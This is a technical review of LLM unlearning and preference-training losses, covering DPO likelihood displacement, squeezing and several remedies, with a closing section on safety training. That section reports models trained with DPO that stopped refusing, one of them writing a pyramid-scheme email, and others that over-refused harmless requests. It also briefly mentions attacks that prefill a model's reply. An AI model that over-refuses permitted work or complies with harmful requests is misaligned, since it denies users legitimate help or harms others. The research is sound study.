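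| Choice of tokens | Gradient ascent | Saturating loss |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | 41.5 |
| Learned scores | 27.2 | 58.5 |
| Correct labels | 39.5 | 86.2 |

Correct labels without a fading loss scored 39.5, a fading loss without labels scored 41.5, and the two together scored 86.2. These are single runs, so a two-point difference means little. Gradient ascent probably wastes good labels because it keeps pushing on names the model has already forgotten, which forces the trainer to stop early or use small steps. Putting the learned score in the exponent, as in the formula above, raised the result for learned scores from 58.5 to 78.1.

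The evidence therefore doesn't favour the shape of the loss over the choice of tokens in principle. In practice, the shape comes first because it needs no token labels. Four automatic ways of choosing tokens scored between 27 and 40 with gradient ascent, all below the saturating loss with no token selection. Learned token scores also improved NPO on a benchmark about real public figures, but only from 8.5 to 18.9, compared with 58.7 for the full method.

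The results also depend on the measure. One method that weights nouns nearly matched the learned scores on extraction strength but scored less than half as high with the judge (35.4 compared with 78.1). The earlier studies of weighted gradient ascent and SatImp relied mainly on extraction strength, so their results may overstate how much the models forgot.

### What the model writes instead

*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes smoothed gradient ascent, which pairs each unwanted example with several "normal" ones, such as similar answers from the retain set or safe text written by GPT-4o-mini. With K examples in a group and a smoothing rate r, the unwanted example has a coefficient of −(1 − r + r/K) and each normal one has −r/K. A negative coefficient means gradient ascent and a positive one means ordinary training, so the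 method teaches the normal text only when r is negative. With K = 5 and r = −2, the coefficients are −2.6 and +0.4.

Smoothed gradient ascent gives every token in the unwanted text its gradient-ascent weight, 1 − p, times a constant. The extra text it trains on reduces the damage but doesn't reliably prevent it. When Pang and colleagues made OPT-2.7B forget a Harry Potter book, its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 16 to about 10^71 with gradient ascent and to 670,000 with the smoothed version at r = −2. On news articles, a Llama model's score for retained knowledge fell from 55 to 0 with gradient ascent and to 1.9 with the smoothed version.

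Even a stable unlearning method may fail to remove a fact. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used NPO on the answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa. The probability of the original sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and the standard measure of shared wording fell from 1.00 to 0.20. But the model still gave the same fact in different words, answering, "She mainly writes in English."

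To see whether this was typical, the researchers sampled other answers from the original model, grouped them by probability, and had a language model judge how similar they were to the unwanted answers. The most probable group was the closest in meaning. During NPO training, probability moved to that group and stayed there. This is an example of the squeezing effect, in which probability lost by one output moves to outputs that were already likely. Gradient ascent did the same at first, but then made these answers unlikely too as the model broke down.

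Li and colleagues therefore also penalize what the model itself considers likely. Their token-level method divides the penalty at each position between the unwanted token, with a share of 1 − λ, and the k most likely tokens, with a share of λ in proportion to their probabilities. If those k tokens have a total probability of M, an alternative with probability p gets an upward push of

p × (1 − λ/M)

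compared with p under gradient ascent. Suppose the unwanted token has a probability of 0.3 and a near-synonym has 0.4. With k = 2 and λ = 0.5, the push on the synonym falls from 0.4 to 0.11. It changes direction only if λ is larger than M, so at a single position the method usually slows the shift without reversing it. Over a full training run, though, the likely alternatives did become less probable.

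The sequence-level version samples whole answers that the model is confident in and adds them to the forget set. On TOFU's 10% task with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 0.64 for forgetting and utility combined, compared with 0.63 for NPO, 0.52 for weighted gradient ascent and 0.65 for a retrained model. The gain over NPO is small on this score, but a language-model judge rated the answers as more natural and less similar to the originals. On hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions, the method brought accuracy close to chance. Its MMLU accuracy was 54%, compared with 48% for weighted gradient ascent and 58% before unlearning.

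A model that has lost a fact should ideally admit that it doesn't know. Gu and colleagues tested this on nine unlearning methods, none of which weights tokens individually. Models trained with gradient ascent or its variants often picked "I don't know" when it was added as an option in multiple-choice questions. But they also often picked "I like the weather in California" when the researchers put it in the same position instead. When the researchers shuffled the options, the rate fell towards chance. The models had been responding to the option's position rather than expressing uncertainty.

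Models trained to refuse often declined to answer open questions but still did well on multiple-choice questions about the same knowledge. Gu and colleagues had more success with ReVa, which starts from a model unlearned by randomizing its internal activations and then trains those activations towards a pattern associated with refusal. In a test that counted only refusals the model repeated when asked again, ReVa's refusal rate was nearly double that of the next-best method.

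## Why can preference training lower the probability of the good answer?

Preference training can lower the probability of the good answer because its best-known loss, direct preference optimization (DPO), depends only on the gap in log-probability between the good response and the bad one. That gap also widens when both become less likely, as long as the bad one falls faster. In one experiment on a small model, the gap grew while the good responses became about 150,000 times less likely. Much of the lost probability can go to whatever response was already most likely. Newer losses limit the fall by pushing down less on bad responses that are already unlikely, by stopping at a fixed gap, or by also training directly on the good response.

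### The DPO gradient

Reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses. It then trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. If R is the reward for a response and β sets the penalty for leaving the reference model, the ideal model gives the response the probability

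π = π_ref × e^(R/β) / Z

where Z is a sum over all possible responses to the prompt. Solving for R gives β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. A standard model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, says that the probability of someone preferring one response to another is the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards. Both rewards contain the same β log Z, so it cancels. This leaves a loss on the language model itself:

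L = −log σ(βm)

m = log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

The margin m measures how much further the model has moved towards the chosen response than towards the rejected one. Z cancels, so the trainer doesn't have to compute it, but the loss then depends only on this difference.

The slope of −log σ(βm) with respect to m is −βσ(−βm). The reference model is frozen, so only the current model's probabilities contribute to the gradient:

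∇L = −βσ(−βm) × [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

The bracket is cross-entropy on the chosen response plus gradient ascent on the rejected one. The factor in front, βσ(−βm), weights both equally and shrinks as the margin grows. Zhang and colleagues start from a version with an extra factor of 1/β, which cancels the first β in the weight.

The sigmoid weight fades slowly at a β of 0.1, the default Rafailov and colleagues use. It starts at 0.5, falls to 0.12 at a margin of 20, and reaches 0.007 at a margin of 50. At a margin of 20, the pair still has about a quarter of its original weight, the same share as under negative preference optimization with this β. For summarization, Rafailov and colleagues use a β of 0.5, which cuts the weight to 0.00005 at a margin of 20.

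### Training without the weight

Without the weight, each pair's gradient would stay at full strength throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues tried this by maximizing the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. When summarizing Reddit posts, the model wrote a word or two and then repeated "when" until it reached the length limit. The researchers dropped this baseline from their summarization and dialogue comparisons because its output was generally meaningless.

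The baseline is called "unlikelihood", but it minimizes log p on the rejected response, which is gradient ascent on the negative log-likelihood. Its failure is therefore not evidence against the unlikelihood loss of Welleck and colleagues, which has a small gradient on tokens that are already unlikely. Removing the weight also removes the reference model, which affects DPO's gradient only through the weight. The experiment therefore supports a fading weight in general, but doesn't test whether that weight should depend on the margin.

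### When the pair differs by one word

DPO handles the Sydney example well. If the chosen response is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the rejected one ends in "Sydney" instead, the upward and downward pushes on the first five words cancel exactly, because they are equal and act in the same context. Unlikelihood training on the whole rejected sentence would have lowered the probability of those words.

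At the last word, the chosen response raises Canberra's logit by 1 − p(Canberra) and lowers each other token's logit by that token's probability. The rejected response has the opposite effect, centred on Sydney. Adding the two cancels every probability:

- Canberra's logit rises by βσ(−βm).
- Sydney's logit falls by βσ(−βm).
- All other logits stay where they are.

The push on Sydney is therefore at full strength even when its probability is 0.99, whereas gradient ascent alone would give a push a hundredth as large. With the loss divided by β, DPO makes the two cities equally likely after about 6 time units, when each has a probability of 0.48. Gradient ascent took 103 time units in the earlier two-answer example, which moved only the wrong answer's logit.

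Most preference pairs have less wording in common. One response might begin "Canberra, an inland city" and the other "It's Sydney, of course". Once the wording differs, the model predicts each later token in a different context, so the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one no longer cancel. Each token in the rejected response then gets the gradient-ascent weight, 1 − p.

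### A growing gap between falling probabilities

The loss is the same whether the chosen response gains 7 log units and the rejected one loses 7, or the chosen response loses 12 and the rejected one loses 26, because both give a margin of 14. Training can therefore reduce the loss even as the chosen response becomes less likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured this effect on Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter language model, using Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. DPO lowered the log-probability of rejected responses by 26.35 on average and that of chosen responses by 11.90, for a margin of 14.45. With β at 0.1, the sigmoid factor that scales the gradient would still be 0.19 at that margin, more than a third of its initial value of 0.5.

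A fall of 11.90 log units makes a whole response about 150,000 times less likely, but spread over 100 tokens, it lowers each token's probability by only about 11%. The chosen response is also just one way of answering well, and its text often comes from a person or another model. DPO can make that exact text less likely and still improve the model's answers, as its benchmark results below show. Whether the fall does harm depends on which other responses become more likely.

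### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain where a penalized token's lost probability goes by following a single gradient-ascent step on one token. With a step size η, the penalized token's logit falls by η(1 − p), where p is its probability. Every other token's logit rises by η times that token's own probability, so the most likely of these rises the most. Because softmax rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, a token whose logit rose only a little can end up less likely than before.

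Suppose a model must name a city and gives Sydney a probability of 0.80, Canberra 0.15, Melbourne 0.04 and Perth 0.01. The table shows the results of two separate steps of gradient ascent from this starting point, one on Perth and one on Sydney, both with η = 1.

| City | Before | After penalizing Perth | After penalizing Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.800 | 0.890 | 0.743 |
| Canberra | 0.150 | 0.087 | 0.198 |
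| Melbourne | 0.040 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| Perth | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Penalizing Perth lowers its probability by only 0.008 but raises Sydney's by 0.090. Most of Sydney's gain comes from Canberra, the right answer. Penalizing Sydney instead makes all three other cities more likely.

This is the squeezing effect, which also appeared in unlearning. Ren and Sutherland prove that the penalized token always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains. For small steps, their update formula implies a rule for the rest. A token that the trainer doesn't penalize gains only if its probability is above

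Σ p(j)² − p(penalized)

where the sum covers every token. In the example, this threshold is 0.654 when the trainer penalizes Perth, so only Sydney gains. It is negative when the trainer penalizes Sydney, so everything else gains. The effect is worst when the penalized token is very unlikely and the model is already confident in another token. If all tokens start out equally likely, the lost probability spreads evenly.

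The amount of squeezing depends on the size of the step as well as its direction. If the trainer penalized Perth with the unlikelihood loss instead, the logits would change in the same proportions but only about a hundredth as much, so the squeezing would be far weaker.

The proof covers only the downward push, in a simplified network where training changes just the last layer. Ren and Sutherland note that the upward push on the chosen response cancels the effect when both pushes act in the same context, as in the one-word pair above. They expect squeezing to dominate when the contexts are dissimilar.

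### Tracking the missing probability

Ren and Sutherland then looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 preference pairs and regularly measured the probability of many other responses to 500 of the prompts, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected responses, answers to other questions, and random sentences.

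During DPO, nearly all of these responses became less likely. To find where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland went through each chosen response and, at every position, took the token to which the model gave the highest probability. The total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, faster than that of the chosen responses had risen during ordinary fine-tuning, from −130 to −90. The model was putting more probability on its top tokens, which need not form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

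Parameter sharing adds to the fall. Paraphrases of rejected responses lost probability faster than paraphrases of chosen ones, although the training data contained neither. If the model represents the chosen and rejected responses similarly, lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one. Ren and Sutherland cite related work by Razin and colleagues, who trace likelihood displacement to this similarity, and consider that explanation compatible with their own.

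Response probabilities also fell faster during DPO in models that had first received more ordinary fine-tuning, which fits the theory because fine-tuning makes predictions more concentrated. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* describes the same problem in models that handle images and text. It attributes the squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability, and says DPO's own weight often fails to suppress their gradient.

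As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland tested fine-tuning the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. This made the rejected responses more likely, so lowering their probability was safer. The resulting model was slightly worse at first, winning 47% of comparisons against a model trained the ordinary way. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. Sampling the rejected responses from the model itself also avoids very unlikely text, which is one reason to train on a model's own mistakes.

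### Easing off on unlikely responses

Mouiche and Bahi keep DPO but weaken the push on a rejected response once it has become unlikely. Their method, Gate-DPO, computes a gate for each rejected response:

g = σ(50 × (s − τ))

In one version, s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities and τ is 0.10. The gate is 0.99 when s is 0.2, 0.5 when s is 0.1, and 0.05 when s is 0.04. In the other version, s is the 10th percentile of the response's token probabilities and τ is 0.005. The gate in that version can't fall below 0.44, so it removes at most 56% of the rejected response's term.

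The gate multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio inside the loss, and the software treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. The gate therefore changes how strongly training raises the chosen response's probability and how strongly it lowers the rejected one's. Suppose the chosen response's probability hasn't changed since the start of training, the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 20, and the gate s is 0.04. Under DPO with β = 0.1, both responses have a sigmoid weight of 0.12. With the gate, the margin inside the sigmoid shrinks from 20 to about 1, so the chosen response's weight rises to 0.48, while the rejected response's weight falls to 0.02.

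Mouiche and Bahi compared Gate-DPO with several other remedies. Identity preference optimization (IPO) aims for a fixed margin. Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls the implicit reward, the log-ratio times β, towards a fixed target. DPO-Shift scales down the rejected term by the same factor for every pair. The table shows changes in log units on Pythia-410M. "Unrelated" responses are those outside the pair.

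| Method | Margin | Chosen | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on both responses | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, whole response | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, least likely tokens | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

With the gate, the probability of the chosen responses rose slightly instead of falling sharply, and unrelated responses suffered much less damage, but the margin was smaller. Cal-DPO did nearly as well without a gate, which suggests that limiting the fall matters more than how it is limited. Fine-tuning on both responses first, as Ren and Sutherland propose, did not help the chosen responses at all here.

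These results come from a very small model and 5,000 preference pairs. The problem varied widely among larger models on the same dataset. DPO lowered the chosen responses by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. The rejected responses in LLaMA-7B also fell by just 0.88, so DPO had hardly changed that model, and we can't tell much from this result about whether it is immune to the problem. Gate-DPO raised the chosen responses in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets.

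There is less evidence that gating improves the answers themselves. AI judges preferred the gated models' answers in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but the test used only 30 prompts. Mouiche and Bahi leave tests on standard benchmarks and human judgements to later work.

### Stopping at a target or fading at both ends

DPO's weight is largest for pairs on which the model has moved the wrong way, and it never reaches zero. IPO changes this by using a squared loss:

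L = (m − 1/(2β))²

IPO weights the gradient by twice the margin's distance from a target of 1/(2β), which is 5 log units at β = 0.1. The gradient shrinks to zero as the margin reaches the target and reverses direction beyond it. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) describes IPO's purpose as preventing overfitting. If people always prefer one response to the other, DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the margin without limit, however strong the penalty for leaving the reference model.

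Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) needs no pairs, only responses labelled as desirable or undesirable. For a desirable response, the loss is

λ × (1 − σ(β(log [π/π_ref] − z₀)))

Here λ is a constant, and z₀ is a reference point that the software estimates from how far the model has moved overall. Undesirable responses have the same loss with the sign of the sigmoid's argument reversed. The slope of this loss is proportional to σ(1 − σ), so it is largest when the response is level with the reference point and shrinks toward zero in both directions.

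The next table compares the weights at β = 0.1, each as a multiple of its value at zero movement. For DPO and IPO, movement is the margin. For KTO, it is one response's log-ratio relative to z₀, counted as positive when it rises for a response labeled desirable or falls for one labeled undesirable.

| Movement, log units | −50 | −20 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.99 | 1.76 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
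| IPO | 11 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −9 |
| KTO | 0.03 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

IPO limits the margin, but it puts no upper limit on the weight of pairs that have moved the wrong way, so a few mislabelled pairs could dominate a batch. KTO gives little weight to responses that have moved far in the wrong direction. That protects it from bad labels, but it may also leave a response uncorrected after training on other data has pushed it that far.

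All three weights depend on how much the responses' probabilities have changed since the start of training, not on the model's confidence, so a response with an initial probability of 0.99 starts with the same weight as one at 0.01. The token-level factor 1 − p still applies inside the gradient. KTO has no paired response to cancel it, so its initial push on Sydney is as weak as gradient ascent's. IPO uses pairs as DPO does, so it keeps the full push when the two responses differ by one word. It also shares DPO's flaw of measuring only the gap between the two responses, although its fixed target limits the damage.

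### A separate brake for each token

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *As Simple as Fine-tuning*, argue that a weight based on the gap works poorly in mathematics, where the two solutions in a pair are often almost identical. In their example, "First 3 + 5 = 8" and "First 3 + 5 = 7" differ only in the last digit, and the model gives the two digits probabilities of 0.8 and 0.05. The correct digit is already 16 times as likely as the wrong one, but the log-probability gap between the solutions is only 2.8. (The paper gives 1.2, the base-10 figure.) If the reference model found both equally likely, DPO's sigmoid would have fallen only from 0.5 to 0.43 at β = 0.1. A larger β would make the weight shrink sooner here but could leave pairs with less overlap undertrained.

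Their bidirectional negative feedback loss (BNF) drops the gap altogether. Each token's push depends on its current probability, p, and its probability under the reference model, p₀. Before dividing by the length of the response, the gradient weight is

- 1 − p, if p is at least p₀
- p (1 − p₀) / p₀, if p is below p₀

BNF's gradient weight is largest at the start and shrinks linearly as the token's probability moves in either direction. If a rejected token starts at a probability of 0.01, its weight falls from 0.99 to 0.099 by the time its probability reaches 0.001. Under gradient ascent, the weight would instead rise to 0.999. BNF therefore stops the runaway fall in probability, but its first step on an unlikely token has as strong a squeezing effect as gradient ascent's.

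The BNF loss is poorly suited to correcting confident mistakes. If Sydney starts at a probability of 0.99, its weight starts at 0.01 and shrinks to 0.005 by the time the probability reaches 0.5. In the two-answer example, BNF would need about 550 time units to lower the wrong answer's probability to 0.5, over five times as long as gradient ascent.

BNF needs no preference pairs and no settings beyond those of ordinary fine-tuning. Mao and colleagues report that it matched the best of the other losses on two benchmarks of general requests, and that models trained with it lost less ability on four reasoning benchmarks. Its lead on general requests was very small at best. Gemma-2-9B's WildBench rating was 1186 with BNF and 1181 with DPO.

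### Training only on the less confident tokens

*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) does nearly the opposite of Gate-DPO and drops the confident tokens. It builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token instead of a comparison with a reference model. ConfPO trains only on tokens whose probability is at or below the average for their response. These made up about 40% of the tokens at the start of training and 45% to 49% at the end.

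The researchers chose this rule after finding that unlikely tokens had much larger gradients, as expected from the factor 1 − p. When they trained only on the confident tokens, the model learned to tell those parts of the chosen and rejected responses apart, but its answers did not improve. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with a baseline's. The win rates are corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

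| Method | Mistral 7B base | Mistral 7B instruct | Llama 3 8B base | Llama 3 8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 4.8% | 24.4% | 6.9% | 33.1% |
| DPO | 18.1% | 36.1% | 25.4% | 43.8% |
| IPO | 13.2% | 28.4% | 22.5% | 42.9% |
| KTO | 12.8% | 32.9% | 24.7% | 41.0% |
| SimPO | 27.1% | 37.0% | 27.0% | 48.8% |
| ConfPO | 28.9% | 39.1% | 28.3% | 49.1% |

DPO greatly improved all four models, regardless of how it changed the probability of the chosen responses, and IPO and KTO did worse than DPO in every comparison. A loss that keeps the chosen response's probability from falling doesn't necessarily produce better answers. ConfPO improved modestly on SimPO, but selecting the same share of tokens at random gave worse results than SimPO. Applying ConfPO's token-selection rule to DPO raised the two base models' scores to 23.3% and 29.4%.

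ConfPO and Gate-DPO conflict less than they seem to. ConfPO trains on every token whose probability is below the response's average. That average may be 0.8, so many of the selected tokens are only moderately uncertain. Gate-DPO weakens its update when the typical token probability in a rejected response nears 0.1, or when the probabilities of its least likely tokens near 0.005. Training could in principle skip both the very likely and the very unlikely tokens.

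Skipping confident tokens can leave the wrong answer in the Sydney pair untouched. If the first five words each have a probability of 0.95 and Sydney has 0.99, the average for the rejected sentence is about 0.957. ConfPO then skips Sydney and pushes down "The capital of Australia is". In the chosen sentence, it selects only Canberra, at 0.005. Yoon and colleagues divide each side by the number of selected tokens, so the push up on Canberra is about a hundred times as strong as the push down on each of the five words. The model would still be corrected, but only by the push up on Canberra in the chosen response.

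### Protecting the chosen response directly

SLIME, the method that Afanasyev and Iov propose, controls the absolute probabilities with separate terms. It adds three losses:

- **An anchor**, which is ordinary cross-entropy on the chosen response, multiplied by 0.1.
- **A floor**, which pushes rejected tokens back up when they become too unlikely. It is weak for likely tokens and grows quickly once a token's probability falls below about 0.29.
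- **A margin term**, which widens the gap in average log-probability per token and switches off completely when the gap reaches 1.5.

Under the paper's settings, the floor balances the margin term's strongest downward push when a rejected token's probability is about 0.015. This prevents runaway updates and much of the squeezing, but it also limits how far a wrong token's probability can fall, unless the push on the chosen response lowers it further.

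Afanasyev and Iov tested SLIME on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, Gemma 3 4B scored 6.15 with SLIME, 5.15 with DPO and 5.03 with SimPO. Removing the anchor lowered SLIME's score to 5.21, and removing the floor lowered it to 5.74, so most of the benefit came from training directly on the chosen response. But on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, Llama 3.2 3B scored 11.1 with DPO and 9.7 with SLIME.

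SLIME has seven settings to tune, while DPO has one. The comparison with other losses may also favor SLIME, because each of those losses used a single setting for all models. With Gemma, SimPO's Arena-Hard score fell from 7.6 before preference training to 0.7 after it, although SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 for all four models in the study by Yoon and colleagues.

A simpler option is to push harder on the chosen response. *AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that DPO suppresses bad responses faster than it promotes good ones. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, the gradient with respect to the rejected probability is five times as large as the gradient with respect to the chosen one. This is the factor 1/p again, which softmax cancels. If both responses were single tokens in separate contexts, the weights on their logits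 would be 0.90 and 0.98, which are nearly equal. *AdaDPO* acknowledges that DPO is balanced in log-probabilities.

Their method, AdaDPO, multiplies β for the chosen response by a per-token version of the ratio

[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] ÷ [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

with a maximum of 2. In effect, it pushes the chosen response up to twice as hard once the model has moved towards it. If the model has moved towards the rejected response instead, the ratio is below 1, and the chosen response gets a smaller share of the push just when it needs more.

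Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with 16 combinations of learning rate and β for each loss. AdaDPO had the higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in 13 of them, and its best result was 48.3%, compared with 46.4% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, AdaDPO scored 41.5% and DPO scored 42.9%, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers suggest that the stronger push might also counteract likelihood displacement, but they leave testing this to future work.

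## What happens when these losses are used against unsafe behaviour?

Training against unsafe behaviour can lead a model to answer harmful requests it used to refuse, or to refuse harmless requests along with the harmful ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has caused both problems, depending largely on the pairs of responses in the training data. Cross-entropy on refusals has given steadier results, provided the data also include suitable harmless requests. Negative preference optimization (NPO) can reduce harmful answers further, but it sometimes makes the model refuse many harmless requests.

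### A short refusal against a long answer

In safety training, the unwanted response is often a long, fluent answer to which the model assigns high probability, and the wanted one is a short refusal in stock phrases. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that the most common opening accounted for more than 20% of responses to harmful requests, but about 1% of responses to normal ones.

Suppose a model would answer a harmful request with 300 tokens that each have a probability of 0.9. The refusal has 15 tokens, of which the first, "Sorry", has a probability of 0.02 and the rest have 0.95 each once the refusal has begun. Cross-entropy on the refusal has a total gradient weight of 1.7, more than half of it on "Sorry". On the harmful answer, the total is 30 for gradient ascent and 270 for unlikelihood, and in both cases nearly all of it falls on tokens that come after the model has begun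 to comply. DPO applies a strong gradient at the first token, where both responses share a context, but later in the harmful answer it acts like gradient ascent.

Overcorrection in safety training usually means over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes two standard tests for this, XSTest and OR-Bench, which use harmless prompts containing risky-sounding language. A model can score high on safety and still over-refuse. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO on pairs from a standard selection method raised safety to 100%, while accuracy on an over-refusal test fell as low as 51.8%.

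### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied likelihood displacement, the fall in the chosen response's probability during preference training. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

Their simplest experiment uses a single prompt that asks whether the model agrees with a statement, with one-word answers. After brief fine-tuning, the researchers trained each model with DPO on that prompt for 100 steps. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" at one stage fell from 0.85 to 0.01. After five steps, "Yes" was among the three answers whose probability had risen most in all eight stable runs, with an average gain of 0.40. This reversal was temporary, and by step 25 most of the probability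 had moved to a lower-case "no". When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to nearly zero, but most of it moved to other spellings of the same word.

If each logit could move independently, DPO on a pair of one-word responses would raise the preferred word's logit, lower the rejected word's and leave the rest unchanged. In a real model, a token's logit is the dot product of that token's vector and the hidden embedding, which the network computes from the text so far. DPO moves the hidden embedding along the difference between the two tokens' vectors, which can change the logits of other tokens too.

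In the following made-up example, each vector has two components, disagreement and emphasis. The token vectors stay fixed, and only the hidden embedding moves.

| Token | Vector | Change in logit per unit moved | Probability before | Probability after four units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.535 |
| Never | (1, 1) | −1 | 0.05 | 0.0006 |
| Yes | (−1, −0.5) | +0.5 | 0.10 | 0.465 |

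Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (0, −1). The disagreement that the two words share cancels out, so training only reduces emphasis, and "Yes" gains the most probability. The DPO loss still falls, because the probability of "Never" has dropped almost to zero. Razin and colleagues prove that overlap between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors pushes the chosen token's probability down. In every pair they measured, the difference between the vectors had a larger component perpendicular to the chosen token's vector than along it.

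For longer responses, they derive a similarity score. Let C be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position in the chosen response, and R the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

C · R − C · C

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. To test this, the researchers trained three models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On one large preference dataset, the order of the scores exactly matched the order of the falls, and training on the lowest-scoring pairs made the chosen responses more likely. Earlier work had suggested counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other, but this count did not predict the falls.

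### When both responses are refusals

Razin and colleagues then took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and trained them to refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to each of about 370 requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe instructions. Refusals counted as better than harmful answers, and a reward model broke ties. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals.

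One pass of DPO over these pairs lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusals of requests outside the training set fell by similar amounts. In one Llama pair, both responses were almost identically worded refusals to write an email promoting a pyramid scheme. After DPO, the model wrote the email. As with "No" and "Never", the difference between two refusals of the same request contains little of what makes either one a refusal. Training only on pairs of two harmful answers also lowered refusal rates.

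The researchers tried three remedies. One added cross-entropy on the chosen response, and another used human-labelled pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest similarity scores, after adjusting the scores for length. The table shows the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
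|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | large drop |
| DPO plus cross-entropy | +20.2 | +28.6 | no drop |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | no drop |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | larger gain than with cross-entropy |

The filtered set contained only about 18 pairs. Training on so few could explain why refusals didn't fall, but not why they rose. The chosen refusals still became much less likely, so the lost probability presumably went to other refusals. Measuring refusals directly is safer than tracking only the log-probability of the chosen response, which would have led a trainer to reject the most effective remedy that used the model's own responses.

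Refusals can also decline when the preference data aren't about safety. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, lowered refusals of harmful requests by 9.1 percentage points. The drop was 6.8 points in a version of the model whose main training included safety data at a late stage. Likelihood displacement may have contributed, and so may people's preference for answers that do what they ask.

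### Raising refusals directly

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, criticize DPO for reducing its gradient weight before the model has learned to refuse. Suppose the log-probability of the harmful answer has fallen by 20, while the probability of "Sorry" has stayed at 0.3. With their β of 0.5, DPO's weight is then close to zero, so further training hardly raises the probability of refusal. Cross-entropy would still push "Sorry" up with a weight of 0.7. They also note that DPO doesn't explicitly lower the probability of responses outside the preference pair, which may become more likely through shared parameters.

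Their method, DOOR, adds cross-entropy on the refusal to NPO on the harmful answer:

L = −log π(refusal) + (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

As before, r compares the harmful answer's probability with its probability under the reference model. In the first term, the refusal follows a randomly chosen number of tokens from the harmful answer. This teaches the model to stop partway through a harmful answer, which helps against attacks that begin the model's reply for it. A separate cross-entropy term on ordinary instructions has four times the weight of the DOOR loss.

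If both responses are single tokens in the same context, DOOR raises the refusal's logit at a rate that starts at 1 and approaches 1 − p as the harmful answer fades, where p is the refusal's probability. The rate therefore falls only once the refusal is likely. Zhao and colleagues say that the rate is constant at 1, but this leaves out the part of the gradient that lowers every logit in proportion to its token's probability.

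A second version, W-DOOR, multiplies the cross-entropy on each refusal token by

(probability under a DPO-trained model / probability under the reference model)^(1/5)

A word such as "cannot" gets a multiplier of 2 if DPO made it 32 times as likely, and 0.5 if DPO made it 32 times less likely. Because both models are frozen, the multiplier doesn't change as the new model grows more confident. It mostly emphasizes words that turn a harmful reply into a refusal, though Zhao and colleagues found some noise in the multipliers.

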